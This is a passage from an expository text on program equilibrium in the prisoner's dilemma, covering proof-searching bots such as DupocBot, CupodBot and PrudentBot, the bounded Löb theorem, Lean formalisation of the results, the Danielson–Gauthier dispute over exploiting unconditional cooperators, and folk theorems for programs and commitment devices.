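- The system can express every computable function, which allows it to describe programs.
- It can write the number k in a number of characters proportional to the number of digits in k.
- It allows abbreviations within proofs.
- If a proof is k characters long, another proof can verify it in at most a fixed multiple of k characters.

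The second assumption matters because DupocBot's code contains k. In the traditional notation of Peano Arithmetic, 5 is written as SSSSS0, with one S for each step up from zero. A statement containing a budget of a billion characters would then itself be more than a billion characters long, so no proof of it would fit within that budget. In ordinary digits, the same number takes ten characters.

This also explains why there is a threshold. The system proves one general statement about all large budgets, and that proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular budget k takes a few extra lines that write out k. Suppose the general proof takes a million characters and the extra lines take a thousand. A program with a budget of 900,000 characters would not find this proof, but one with a budget of two million would. Increasing the budget tenfold adds only one digit to each mention of k,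 so the proof also fits within all larger budgets.

If the budget k is too small for the copies to prove that each other will cooperate, both defect. Critch proves that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it, and its value would depend on the formal system and on how the programs are written. A player who submits DupocBot with a given budget therefore cannot tell from the theorem alone whether it is large enough.

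Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different budgets. A program is G-fair if it cooperates when it finds a proof of its opponent's cooperation within k characters plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if both budgets are large enough. In Howard's hierarchy of step limits, programs with different limits always defected against each other, because one reached its limit before the other had moved. DupocBot avoids this problem because a program with a budget of two million characters can find a proof about one with a budget of two billion without simulating the other's search.

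DupocBot thus cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify. If an opponent's code is so tangled that no short proof can establish what it does, DupocBot defects even if the opponent would have cooperated.

Critch and colleagues also show that the programs can use random numbers. In their version, a program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When the search budget is large and q is at least 1/2, two copies of the program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For example, if q is 0.95, both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

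### Cooperating unless there is proof of defection

DupocBot defects if it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. A more generous program would cooperate unless it found a proof that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", and others call it CupodBot.

```
search for a proof of at most k characters
    that the opponent's program defects against this program
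if there is one, defect
otherwise, cooperate
```

CupodBot never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will defect. However, it can be exploited itself. With a budget of 10 characters, it finds no proof that the unconditional defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0.

For large budgets, two copies of CupodBot both defect, which is surprising because each needs a proof before it defects. Let p(k) be the statement "CupodBot with budget k defects against its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CupodBot finds it and defects, so p(k) is true. This implication is the assumption of the bounded Löb theorem, so both copies find a proof of p(k) and defect.

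In the step-limited matcher and ε-grounded FairBot, the built-in default or opening move decided what two copies did. Proof-based programs with large budgets do the opposite of their default when they meet a copy, because the self-fulfilling proof is always a proof of the move that the program makes after a successful search.

Critch and colleagues warn that two companies or other institutions might be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they open their records to each other, a prediction of defection could become self-fulfilling. The researchers therefore advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to adopt DupocBot's policy first.

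They also draft a "cooperative affidavit" that two such institutions could sign. It declares that the document and the attached inspection records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both will cooperate. The prediction is self-fulfilling because each institution can read it and has a policy of cooperating once it can tell that the other will. The affidavit adds no penalties, so it works only if both institutions really have this policy.

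### Programs that consider their own move

DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Danielson's conditional cooperator instead required that the opponent would cooperate if the program itself did, and it was unclear what the program would do against its own copy. Critch and colleagues analyse a related program called CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which looks for a proof of that implication.

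CIMCIC is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving that if it cooperates, the opponent will too. Two CIMCICs with large budgets cooperate with each other. A short proof that both cooperate would, with a few more lines, give each of them the proof it needs, so the prediction that they cooperate is again self-fulfilling. CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other for the same reason.

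The "if" in these statements is weaker than in Danielson's condition. In formal logic, "if a, then b" is true whenever a is false. If CIMCIC found a proof that it defects, that proof would therefore satisfy its condition for cooperating. CIMCIC would then cooperate, making the proof wrong, so it never finds such a proof in a sound system.

The same feature of logic ruins a program called DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent"), which is meant to prevent exploitation. DIMCID looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues set DIMCID's game against the unconditional cooperator as an easy exercise, and their answer was that both cooperate.

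Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this answer is wrong. With a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every opponent.

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. Then "DIMCID cooperates" is false, so a few more lines prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects".
3. DIMCID finds this proof and defects.
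4. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, and by the bounded Löb theorem it does defect once its budget is large enough.

The argument does not depend on the opponent's behaviour. DIMCID gets 3 against the unconditional cooperator only because it defects against every opponent.

### Settling DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and that CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two programs seem to be identical except that C and D are exchanged, so they should make opposite moves. Because DupocBot is unexploitable, it would have to be the one that defects, giving (D, C). This argument is incomplete because the proof checker is part of both programs, and exchanging C and D in the rest of the code does not exchange them inside the checker. For example, if the formal system wrote one move as 0 and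 the other as 1, a proof about cooperation might be shorter than the matching proof about defection.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by specifying a formal system that treats the two moves alike. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They also count every symbol in a proof as one unit of length. Exchanging the two symbols throughout any proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. The method for naming programs inside statements must also ensure that exchanging the symbols in DupocBot's name gives CupodBot's name.

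The rest of the argument is short.

1. Suppose that Row submits DupocBot, Column submits CupodBot, and their moves are x and y.
2. Exchange C and D everywhere. Row's program becomes CupodBot and Column's becomes DupocBot. Every search succeeds or fails as before, so Row now plays the opposite of x and Column the opposite of y.
3. The new match has the same two programs as the old one, with the seats swapped. Row's CupodBot must therefore play y, as Column's CupodBot did before.
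4. So y is the opposite of x, and the only possible results are (C, D) and (D, C).
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so the result is (D, C).

DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0 for every budget, including very small ones. Both searches fail, so both programs make their default move. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot cannot find a proof of this within its budget.

The table combines the results for large budgets, with Row's move first.

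| Row's program | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CC | DD |
| **CupodBot** | CC | DD | CD | DD | open | DD |
| **CIMCIC** | CC | DD | CC | open | CC | DD |
| **DIMCID** | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD |

Another of the ten open problems was how DupocBot plays against DIMCID. DIMCID is now known to defect, so DupocBot must defect too, because it is unexploitable. CupodBot against CIMCIC remains open. CupodBot never exploits an opponent, which rules out (D, C), but the other three results are still possible. Duclaux and colleagues show that the answer depends on how long a proof that a search has failed must be, which logicians do not know.

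The list also includes a game with a third move, "encroach", that is even more tempting and harmful than defecting. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with −2, and if both encroach they get 0 each. A sensible program would aim for mutual cooperation first, then for mutual defection, and encroach only if it could secure neither. Nobody has yet built a version with a finite budget that does this reliably. The program's second proof search would have to account for the failure of the first, but the bounded Löb theorem covers only searches that succeed.

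### Proving outcomes instead of running the programs

Arguments about programs that prove things about each other are easy to get wrong, as the exercise on DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. They designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, about 159,000 lines in two months. The agents' errors cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel would reject the proof. A sceptical reader still has to check that the ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of a program's move, mean what they should.

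The Lean work also replaces an assumption behind the bounded theorem with a proved result. Critch and colleagues assume that the system can verify any proof in a length proportional to that of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, in which the length of the verification grows at most as the sixteenth power of the length of the proof. This is enough because the argument only verifies proofs that are very short compared with k.

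These results were all obtained without running the programs against each other. The search in the code of Critch and colleagues goes through every text in alphabetical order, using an alphabet of 100 characters. There are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of exactly 50 characters, far more than any computer could check, and a useful proof would be much longer. Duclaux and colleagues likewise note that the searches are finite but impractical, so they prove theorems about what the programs do.

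A better search order could make some matches practical to run. The bounded Löb theorem does not depend on the order in which a program examines candidate proofs. Two copies of DupocBot that both started with the proof that they cooperate would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a more intelligent search could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer, and they ask how different the two programs could be and still cooperate this way.

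The order helps only if there is a proof to find. Against the unconditional defector, the program could save time by also looking for a proof that its opponent defects and stopping when it found one. Against CupodBot, no text of up to k characters is a proof of either kind, so DupocBot would have to check them all before it defected.

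## Telling a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one

The proof-based FairBot cooperates with the unconditional cooperator and gets 2, although it could safely get 3 by defecting. The ε-grounded FairBot and Gauthier's constrained maximiser do the same.

To gain that point, a program has to find out whether its opponent would have cooperated anyway. Danielson and Gauthier disagreed about whether it should try. Finding out is also harder than FairBot's task, because FairBot only has to determine what the opponent will do in the present match.

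### The dispute over the reciprocal cooperator

Danielson saw a gap in Gauthier's argument. If it is rational to cooperate only when doing so benefits the cooperator, then it is rational to cooperate with those who would otherwise defect, but there is no reason to cooperate with people who always cooperate. His reciprocal cooperator therefore exploits them. Philipps compares a conditionally cooperative merchant, who always sells at a fair price, with a reciprocally cooperative one, who sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

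Gauthier replied that the reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster". Danielson answered that, in a population, conditional cooperators indirectly support straightforward maximisers, because they support the unconditional cooperators that the maximisers live off. Reciprocal cooperators would drive out both the unconditional cooperators and the maximisers. Philipps illustrates this with Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes have nothing to eat.

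We can check Danielson's reply with the usual payoffs. Suppose a population is 50 per cent unconditional cooperators, 20 per cent unconditional defectors, and 30 per cent either conditional or reciprocal cooperators. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the average payoffs per encounter are as follows.

| | If the 30% are conditional cooperators | If the 30% are reciprocal cooperators |
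|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperators (50%)** | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| **Conditional or reciprocal cooperators (30%)** | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| **Defectors (20%)** | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As Danielson argued, the defectors do better than the conditional cooperators and worse than the reciprocal ones. But the defectors get 2.0 in both cases, so the reciprocal cooperators take nothing from them. The reciprocal cooperators get ahead by exploiting the same victims as the defectors, and the population's average payoff falls from 1.74 to 1.59.

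With these payoffs, defectors do better than conditional cooperators only while unconditional cooperators outnumber conditional ones. That cannot last if each type spreads according to its payoff. An unconditional cooperator gets 0 from a defector where a conditional cooperator gets 1, so unconditional cooperators decline relative to conditional ones until defectors fall behind. Danielson's policy matters mainly after that, because it leaves no unconditional cooperators for later defectors to exploit.

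*Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) returned to how different kinds of reciprocity compete. In their general account of reciprocal preferences, Sethi and Somanathan had found that a wide variety of strategies could survive evolutionary pressure, but conjectured that fewer would survive if reciprocal strategies had to compete with one another. Conditional and reciprocal cooperators are a simple case. They cooperate with each other, but the reciprocal type earns an extra point from each unconditional cooperator by defecting. The conditional type therefore declines relative to the reciprocal type until no unconditional cooperators are left, after which the two types earn the same.

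Philipps rejects Danielson's reply on moral grounds because, applied to people, it would mean that a state should get rid of the careless to reduce the income of profiteers, or get rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. He still takes the argument seriously, because people use similar ones in politics and law. Jeremy Bentham, for example, defended usury by arguing that usurers, like pikes among carp, shake others out of their sluggishness.

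Barasz and colleagues favour defecting against an unconditional cooperator, and think that sympathy for it comes from imagining it as a person. They describe someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

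They add that the case would change if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, since the host might then do well to negotiate. It would also change if the host cared about viruses as much as about friends, because the payoffs would no longer form a prisoner's dilemma. This second point weakens Gauthier's objection for programs. If the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, a player who would be sorry to exploit a harmless opponent does not value the result at 3.

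### Reasons to cooperate anyway

Danielson's first premise, that rationality requires exploiting the unconditional cooperator, holds if no one else reacts. In a program game, other programs can read an exploiter's code. Duclaux and colleagues include TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against the unconditional cooperator and copies the opponent's move. DupocBot cooperates with the unconditional cooperator, so TitForTatBot cooperates with DupocBot and both get 2. A program that exploits the unconditional cooperator can get no more than 1 against TitForTatBot. Whether exploitation raises a program's total score therefore depends on whether unconditional cooperators or TitForTatBots are more common.

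In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld uses this to argue that there is a reason to cooperate even when the opponent's code simply returns "cooperate". Suppose that Column picks a program at random from a hierarchy. Level 0 cooperates unconditionally, and each higher level cooperates if its opponent cooperates with the level below. When Row's program meets level 0, it may be in a simulation run by a higher-level program.

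The arithmetic is the same as for ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose Column submits level 0 with probability ε and each further level 1 − ε times as often as the one below it. If Row's program defects against one level, it gains 1 point there and loses 2 at the next. When ε is 0.05, it loses 1.9 points on average for every point it gains, and defecting lowers Row's expected score for any ε below 1/2.

Filan objected that most things in the world are not agents. A program with this attitude would have to consider what a water bottle might have done if physics were different. He also pointed out that people do submit badly written programs, which a good program should exploit. Oesterheld agreed that the right response depends on where the opponent came from. Nobody is likely to simulate one's behaviour towards a water bottle. But if an expert on program equilibrium submits an unconditional cooperator,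 something odd is probably going on. In a tournament he would mostly exploit unconditional cooperators, since he imagines that perhaps 30 per cent of entries do nothing useful.

A program could try to apply this distinction itself, acting as FairBot towards opponents that someone designed strategically and defecting against everything else. Different programmers would write the test differently, and some would get it wrong. Two proof-based programs would also have to prove that they classify each other correctly. Every complication in a program's code makes it harder for others to prove that it will cooperate.

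### Why one match does not contain enough information

Some programs decide their move only by searching for proofs about the present match. Barasz and colleagues show that if Peano Arithmetic proves that such a program cooperates with FairBot, the program must also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator.

1. By assumption, there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. Peano Arithmetic can prove that this happens.
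3. So when X faces FairBot, "the opponent cooperates with X" is provable. It is also provable when X faces the unconditional cooperator.
4. X's searches therefore give the same results against both opponents, and X makes the same move.

FairBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate with it. To achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and still exploit the unconditional cooperator, a program has to examine how its opponent behaves in some other match.

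A more direct test would be whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In the repeated game, a player can test this by defecting once and watching the response. In the one-shot game, a program makes only one move, so it has to reason about a defection that may never occur. Filan suggested that a program could first search for a proof that if it defects, its opponent will cooperate, and defect if it finds one. Otherwise, the program could follow CIMCIC's rule and cooperate if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

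This program exploits the unconditional cooperator and cooperates with its own copy. Two copies make the same move, so "if I defect, my copy cooperates" is true only if the program cooperates. But a proof of that statement would make the program defect, so a sound system contains no such proof. The program then goes on to its second search, which succeeds.

But the suggestion fails against FairBot. The result about X also covers programs that, like this one, search for proofs about their own moves. Because the program exploits the unconditional cooperator, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that the program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot therefore defects, and so does the program. Oesterheld suspected in the interview that incompleteness would cause this kind of problem.

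### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues solve the problem with a program called PrudentBot, which also checks how the opponent plays against the unconditional defector.

```
search for a proof in Peano Arithmetic
    that the opponent's program cooperates with this program
search for a proof in Peano Arithmetic plus "Peano Arithmetic is consistent"
    that the opponent's program defects against the unconditional defector
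if both searches succeed, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

In the original version, neither search has a length limit. The first search makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The second search finds no proof that the unconditional cooperator defects against the unconditional defector, because it cooperates with every program. PrudentBot therefore defects against the unconditional cooperator and gets 3.

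PrudentBot's game against FairBot takes more work.

1. FairBot would cooperate with the unconditional defector only if Peano Arithmetic proved that the defector cooperates.
2. Peano Arithmetic proves that the defector defects. If it also proved the opposite, it would be inconsistent.
3. The stronger system assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, so it proves that FairBot defects against the defector. PrudentBot's second search succeeds, and Peano Arithmetic can verify that it does.
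4. All that remains is for PrudentBot to prove that FairBot cooperates, while FairBot searches for a proof that PrudentBot cooperates. Two FairBots are in the same position, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate.

When PrudentBot meets a copy of itself, the second search concerns how PrudentBot treats the unconditional defector. PrudentBot would cooperate with the defector only if Peano Arithmetic proved that the defector cooperates, so the first three steps apply again. It then follows from Löb's theorem that both copies cooperate.

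The second search needs a stronger system because of the third step. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, FairBot would find a "proof" that the defector cooperates, and would cooperate with it. A proof that FairBot defects has to rule this out, and by Gödel's second theorem Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that used Peano Arithmetic for both searches would therefore defect against its own copy.

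An even stronger system in the second search would let PrudentBot recognise more cooperators at no risk, because the first search still protects it. But programs that rely on stronger systems are harder for others to analyse. For example, proving that PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator takes a system that assumes the consistency of the system used in PrudentBot's second search. Filan remarks that programmers therefore have to coordinate on their proof systems.

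Oesterheld finds the second search somewhat "hacky", since it doesn't test whether the opponent's cooperation depends on PrudentBot's own move. Barasz and colleagues describe a program, JustBot, that passes the test without this dependence. JustBot cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. It defects against the unconditional defector, so it passes PrudentBot's test and the two cooperate. But JustBot never checks whether its opponent cooperates with JustBot itself, so a program that cooperated with FairBot and defected against JustBot would get a payoff of 3.

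The test can also misclassify a conditional cooperator as an unconditional one. A program might cooperate with the unconditional defector but treat every other program as FairBot does. PrudentBot would defect against it, and the program would defect in return. Each would get 1 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

### Why no program is best against everyone

Barasz and colleagues show by a diagonal argument that no program does at least as well as every other against all opponents, although Danielson's claim that reason requires the reciprocal cooperator suggests that one program might be the best to submit. For any program X, there is a program Y that cooperates with every program except X. Against Y, X gets at most 1, while any other program gets 3 if it defects and 2 if it cooperates.

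Y is a contrived program that singles out X by its text. But the problem remains even if every program must decide by searching for proofs about behaviour, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. If two such programs ever behave differently, some third program of the same kind cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with the unconditional defector. It therefore cooperates with the unconditional cooperator but defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, because both defect against the unconditional defector.

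An opponent can also be too hard to analyse. Let PA+K be Peano Arithmetic extended K times, each time with the assumption that the previous system is consistent. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that WaitFairBot's opponent cooperates. Proving that WaitFairBot cooperates requires a system stronger than PA+K. Any proof-searching program of this kind that defects against the unconditional defector fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

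Barasz and colleagues regard PrudentBot as good enough for the opponents one might expect to meet. Some of these would ignore their opponent and others would respond sensibly to its behaviour, while a TrollBot or a JustBot would be unlikely to turn up by chance. They have not managed to turn this judgement into a formal definition of a best program.

### What it costs to prove that a search fails

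A real PrudentBot has a proof budget, which creates a new difficulty for its second search. To show that DupocBot defects against the unconditional defector, PrudentBot must prove that DupocBot's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search fails may be too long to fit within that search's own budget. Their argument uses AntiBot, a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. AntiBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

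1. Suppose that AntiBot finds a proof. It then cooperates, although the system has proved that it defects. A sound system cannot prove a false statement, so AntiBot finds no proof.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and it defects.
3. The statement "AntiBot defects against its copy" is now true, but it has no proof of up to k symbols.
4. A proof that AntiBot falls back on its default move would be a proof of that same statement. It must therefore be longer than k symbols.

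A longer proof does exist, which goes through every text of up to k symbols and checks that none proves the statement, but its length grows exponentially with k. Nobody knows how much shorter such proofs can be in general. The question reduces to how long a proof the system needs to show that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must be at least some fixed positive power of n. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is still unknown whether about n symbols are enough.

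This affects even simple opponents. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, within its own budget, that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same budget, fails. Both cooperate if that proof fits within the budget; otherwise DupocBot defects and gets 3. Two copies of DupocBot avoid the problem because each needs a proof that the other's search succeeds, and Löb's theorem provides a short one.

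Duclaux and colleagues analyse a PrudentBot that runs both of its searches in the same system with the same budget. The table shows its results against fourteen programs when budgets are large, listing PrudentBot's move first. The last two columns differ where the result depends on whether the budget is large enough to prove that a search fails.

| Opponent | What the opponent does | Proof too long | Proof fits |
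|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | Always cooperates | DC | DC |
| **Unconditional defector** | Always defects | DD | DD |
| **DupocBot** | Cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates | DD | CC |
| **CupodBot** | Defects if it proves that its opponent defects | DC | DD |
| **CIMCIC** | Cooperates if it proves that its cooperation implies its opponent's | DD | CC |
| **DIMCID** | Defects against everyone | DD | DD |
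| **DIMDID** | Defects if it proves that its defection implies its opponent's | DC | DD |
| **PrudentBot** | Plays as a copy | DD | CC |
| **TitForTatBot** | Copies its opponent's move against the unconditional cooperator | DD | DD |
| **DBot** | Reverses its opponent's move against the unconditional defector | DC | DC |
| **OBot** | Cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both unconditional programs | DD | DD |
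| **EBot** | Runs its opponent against up to three other programs | DC | CC |
| **CupodTrollBot** | Defects only against CupodBot | DC | DC |
| **DupocTrollBot** | Defects only against DupocBot | DC | DC |

PrudentBot cooperates with four of the fourteen programs if the proofs fit, but defects against all of them, including its own copy, if the proofs are too long. This determines whether two copies of PrudentBot are a program equilibrium. If the proofs fit, the copies get 2 each, and neither player can do better by switching programs because PrudentBot is unexploitable.

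If the proofs are too long, the two copies of PrudentBot get 1 each, and Row could do better with a program that cooperates with everyone except the exact text of the unconditional defector. Column's PrudentBot can work out how this program behaves by comparing two short texts, without proving that any search fails. PrudentBot would then cooperate, and both players would get 2. It could safely have exploited this opponent, but its second search gives the wrong answer.

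The original PrudentBot avoids this question by moving to a stronger system, but a version with a limited budget cannot. It could instead give its second search a much larger budget than its first, large enough for the exponentially long proof. Barasz and colleagues state that finite versions of their programs behave like the unlimited ones if the programmer chooses the right parameters. But the second search would then be enormous, and the first is already impractical.

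### Tests for programs that simulate

A program that runs its opponent doesn't have to prove that a search fails. EBot, which Duclaux and colleagues took from an earlier tournament, first runs its opponent against the unconditional defector and defects if the opponent cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against the unconditional cooperator and then, if necessary, against the matcher. It cooperates if the opponent cooperates with either of these two.

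The first simulation detects the unconditional cooperator. The third allows EBot's own copy to pass the test, which it would otherwise fail because it defects against both unconditional programs. The copy cooperates with the matcher because the matcher defects against the defector and cooperates with the cooperator. EBot therefore cooperates with its copy.

But EBot never checks what its opponent will do to EBot, so other programs can exploit it. TitForTatBot passes EBot's test by defecting against the defector and cooperating with the cooperator. It then defects against EBot because EBot exploits the unconditional cooperator, leaving EBot with a payoff of 0.

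Oesterheld suggests having ε-grounded FairBot first check whether its opponent is simply an unconditional cooperator or never uses the code it receives, and defect in either case. He considers such checks useful for winning tournaments but an unsatisfying solution. A programmer can defeat the second check by writing an unconditional cooperator that reads its opponent's code and ignores it.

ε-grounded FairBot can also use PrudentBot's test, but its random stop interferes with the test. Suppose the program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent once against the unconditional defector. If the opponent cooperates in that run, the program defects; if not, it behaves as FairBot. The extra run doesn't make the computation endless, because the unconditional defector runs no other program. However, a copy of the program cooperates with the defector with probability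 ε, and then looks like an unconditional cooperator.

This small error builds up along the chain of simulations. If a is the probability that the program cooperates with its copy, then a = ε + (1 − ε)²a, which gives a = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.05, two copies cooperate only about 51 per cent of the time. If the program instead treats its opponent as an unconditional cooperator only after the opponent has cooperated with the defector three times in a row, a rises to about 99.8 per cent. The program still averages 2.95 against the real unconditional cooperator.

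Asking what the opponent would do if the program defected has a clearer meaning in games where programs can run each other but cannot read each other's code. Oesterheld points out that a program could run the opponent and answer each of its calls with a fixed move. If the answer is always D, FairBot defects except when its random stop makes it cooperate, while the unconditional cooperator makes no calls and cooperates. This test comes closer to Danielson's distinction than PrudentBot's does, because it varies the program's own move instead of substituting another program. It does not work on opponents that search for proofs or compare texts, since they make no calls.

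## How reading each other's code changes the equilibria

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. The program game has infinitely many, and some of them are very unequal.

In the ordinary game, a player who switches to defecting gains a point because the opponent's move stays the same. In the program game, the opponent's program may respond to the switch. Cooperation is stable if this response lowers the player's payoff by at least as much as the switch would have raised it. The range of stable outcomes therefore depends on how far a program can lower the payoff of a player who switches.

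### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A program can push a player's payoff down to the minimax payoff, the most the player can secure against a hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1.

Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that equilibria can produce almost any payoffs above this level. As Cooper and colleagues restate the theorem, a list of average payoffs, one for each player, results from some program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

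- The payoffs are feasible. The players can produce them if each draws a move at random, with fixed probabilities and independently of the others.
- The payoffs are individually rational. Every player gets at least their minimax payoff.

The theorem assumes a programming language in which every program halts. Each player submits one definite program, although it may output probabilities. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

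The proof uses text matching. Suppose the target payoffs arise when Row draws a move from the probabilities s₁ and Column draws one from s₂. Each player submits a program that refers to the other's.

```
Row's program:
if the opponent's source code is Column's program, draw a move from s₁
otherwise, play whatever holds Column to the minimax payoff

Column's program:
if the opponent's source code is Row's program, draw a move from s₂
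otherwise, play whatever holds Row to the minimax payoff
```

If both players submit these programs, they get the target payoffs. If Row submits anything else, the text doesn't match the one Column's program checks for, and Row gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no higher than the target. The same is true for Column. No two-player equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because the player could switch to a program that ignores the opponent and picks its action at random with the safest probabilities. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this guarantees the minimax payoff.

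For the prisoner's dilemma, the two conditions reduce to the rule that neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row gets 1 + 2q − p on average and Column gets 1 + 2p − q. Both payoffs are at least 1 if the rule holds. Every pair of probabilities that meets this rule is the outcome of some program equilibrium.

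### An equilibrium that favours one player

Suppose Row's program always cooperates with Column's, while Column's cooperates with Row's with probability 0.6. Each program defects if the other's text is not the expected one. Row gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Column gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 3 otherwise, for an average of 2.4.

Row can see from Column's code that Column's program will defect 40 per cent of the time, but Row has no better reply. If Row switched to any other program, Column's program would defect every time and Row would get a payoff of at most 1. Column has no reason to switch either, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

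| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Always | 60% of the time | 1.2 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Always | 50% of the time | 1 | 2.5 | Yes, but Row gains nothing over mutual defection |
| Always | 40% of the time | 0.8 | 2.6 | No, Row would rather defect |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that researchers in this field look for good equilibria, roughly meaning Pareto-optimal ones. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. This standard rules out mutual defection but not the unequal split. In that split, Row gets 1.2 and Column gets 2.4, for a total of 3.6 instead of 4, but any outcome that gives Row more gives Column less.

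### Commitment devices

Programs are one way to make a conditional commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies a more abstract kind called a commitment device. A device is a rule that picks its owner's move in response to the opponent's device.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, the result is mutual cooperation. A spouse may also go without a lawyer, in which case the other side's lawyer cannot respond to what that spouse is about to do. Kalai and colleagues require this option so that commitment is voluntary.

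A device responds to the other device, not to the move the other device produces. This avoids the contradictions that arise when moves depend on each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's selling price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. If each shop instead advertises a posted price of $500 and promises to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450.

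Kalai and colleagues also prove a stronger folk theorem, in which the players can coordinate their random choices. This coordination adds new average payoffs in a game where each player can fight or relinquish, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's move changes the payoffs by the same amount whatever the other player does.

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
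| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The best arrangement that treats both players alike is to toss a coin to decide who fights, which gives each an average of 5. If the players instead randomise independently, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish. When each fights with probability x, each gets an average of 10x − 8x², which is at most 3.125. Tennenholtz's theorem therefore does not cover the even split.

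The devices of Kalai and colleagues use two numbers instead of the coin. Each device contains the agreed plan, a fallback move, and a number between 0 and 1 that its owner picks at random.

1. If both devices contain the same plan, the devices add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
2. If the result is below 0.5, Row fights and Column relinquishes. Otherwise they do the reverse.
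3. If the plans differ, both devices play their fallback moves, which in this game means that both fight.

If Column's number is random, the result is random whatever number Row picks. A player who changes the plan gets at most 2. The players are randomising over devices here, which Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover. Fortnow (2008) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that Tennenholtz's programs could achieve similar results if players could choose them at random.

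### Contracts that refer to contracts

Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, object to models that put a "reciprocal contract" on the list of available choices, because the modeller then obtains cooperation by deciding which contracts exist. The flexible lawyer is open to this objection. Peters and Szentes instead fix a formal language that includes arithmetic and let players write any contract in it.

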